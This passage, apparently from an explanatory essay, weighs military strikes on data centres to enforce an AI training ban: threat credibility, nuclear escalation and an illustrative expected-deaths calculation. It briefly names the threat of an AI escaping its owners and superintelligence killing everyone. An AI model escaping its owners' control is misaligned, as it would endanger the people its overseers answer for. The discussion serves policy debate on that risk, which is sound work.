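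Coalition members can also publicly back away from a threat. In August 2012 President Obama warned Syria that using chemical weapons would cross a red line. A year later, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The British parliament voted against joining a military response, Obama decided to ask Congress for approval, and the strike never happened. Syria did agree to give up its declared stockpile under a deal with Russia and the United States, so the threat had some effect even though the governments wavered. But Syria used sarin again in 2017. The governments had a clear line and strong evidence, which a coalition deciding whether to bomb a data centre would probably lack.

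Commitments can also make a leader too willing to strike. A president who has signed a treaty and repeated its threat for years may worry that backing down would make his other promises, such as those to defend allies, look empty. He might then order a strike on evidence that he privately finds weak. A firmer commitment by the coalition makes a rival less likely to suspect a bluff, but it also makes it harder for members to stop if someone notices a mistake.

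### A nuclear-armed state that promises to retaliate

Suppose a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement starts a forbidden training run and threatens to answer any attack with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky advocates destroying the data centre anyway, and making that policy unmistakable beforehand. Even a nuclear war would be a smaller loss if he is right that the run could kill everyone, including the people of that country.

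A defender of this view could add that the promise to retaliate is also hard to believe. Firing nuclear missiles wouldn't bring back the destroyed chips, and it would probably lead to the destruction of the country that fired them. A leader who could see that the attack was over and had hit nothing else would have strong reason not to escalate.

The best reason for doubting that the threat would deter comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that coercive threats on sufficiently important matters "can be countered with nuclear risk or piecemeal nuclear use". A leader facing a strike could disperse his missiles, put his forces on alert, or use a single nuclear weapon against a military target. Each step would make a wider war more likely and leave the coalition to decide whether to continue. Yudkowsky's policy requires it to continue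 every time, so if the other leader had made a similar resolution, neither side could back down.

The attacked country's leaders might also misunderstand the strike. According to Delaney, China doesn't appear to have long-range missiles that Washington would know were carrying conventional warheads. American officials would have minutes to decide whether the warheads were nuclear. Even a plainly conventional attack could look like the start of a campaign against the country's nuclear forces, especially if its leaders already believed that the attacker wanted to dominate them. Brundage warns that a state which thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel it has to strike first.

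Fearon also questions one of the reasons for attacking. He doesn't think AGI would let a country disarm a nuclear power that had prepared its forces well. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and keep its command systems off networks, and the attacker could never test its plan beforehand. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop bombs that arrived by another route. If so, the United States could lose the race to AGI and still be safe from conquest. That seriously weakens the case for a strike meant to prevent a rival's dominance, provided leaders believe it. It doesn't weaken the case for a strike meant to stop an AI from escaping its owners, because nuclear weapons might not deter a machine as they do governments.

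### Counting lives

A simple, illustrative calculation that counts only lives shows how much depends on the size of each danger. Nobody knows the real probabilities.

Suppose a strike carries a 10% risk of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people. The death toll comes from a 2022 study in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues. They estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion. Other scientists doubt that so much soot would rise high enough to stay in the air for years. China also has far fewer warheads than Russia, so a war with China might kill fewer people.

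The strike would cause 500 million expected deaths (10% of 5 billion). Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the strike saves lives on average only if it cuts that risk by more than 6.25 percentage points. If it removes a tenth of the extinction risk from ASI, that risk must start above 62.5% for the strike to save lives on average.

This counts some people twice, because many of the war's victims would have died anyway if ASI was going to kill everyone. Let *x* be the average war deaths as a share of humanity, here 0.0625, and let *r* be the share of the danger that the strike removes. If the survivors of a war face the same remaining danger as everyone else, and each death counts only once, the strike breaks even when the danger is

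*x* / (*x* + *r*(1 − *x*)),

which comes to 40% in this example.

| Risk of nuclear war | Deaths in the war | Share of the ASI danger removed | Danger needed, simple sum | Danger needed, counting each death once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 billion | A tenth | 62.5% | 40% |
| 1% | 5 billion | A tenth | 6.25% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 5 billion | A tenth | Impossible | 59% |
| 10% | 2 billion | A tenth | 25% | 20% |
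| 10% | 5 billion | Half | 12.5% | 12% |
| 10% | 5 billion | A hundredth | Impossible | 87% |

Whether a strike is worthwhile depends less on the assumed death toll of a nuclear war than on the estimated danger from AI. Cutting the toll from 5 billion to 2 billion halves the danger needed to justify a strike, while people's estimates of the danger run from well under 1% to near certainty. If a strike carries a 10% risk of nuclear war and each death counts once, someone who puts the danger at 95% would find it worthwhile if it removed about a third of 1% of that danger, which almost any strike would do. For someone who puts the danger at 10%, the figure that MIRI attributes to many experts, the same strike has to remove 60% of it. At 1%, no strike could save enough lives to justify that risk of war.

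The second large disagreement is over how much of the danger one strike removes. Destroying a project might remove most of the danger for a while if every other capable country has stopped, but it removes very little if several others are six months behind. The case for a strike is therefore much stronger under a working global ban than when one competitor attacks another. If the target has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, the risk of nuclear war might be far below 1%, and much smaller benefits would be enough to justify a strike.

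Counting deaths leaves out some things people care about. Extinction would also prevent future people from being born, and including them makes strikes look better. The count omits the loss of freedom that some people fear from a rival's dominance. Delaney thinks reasonable people can differ on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much they would mind sharing the future with China, and how likely researchers are to make ASI safe with or without more time.

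A government would make the threat before it had to decide whether to strike. If the threat deterred nine would-be builders out of ten, the government would not have to risk war in those nine cases. The policy might then save lives overall even if each strike, taken alone, would cause more deaths than it prevented. But when the tenth builder went ahead, the government would have a good reason to back down, and a rival who understood this might expect it to.
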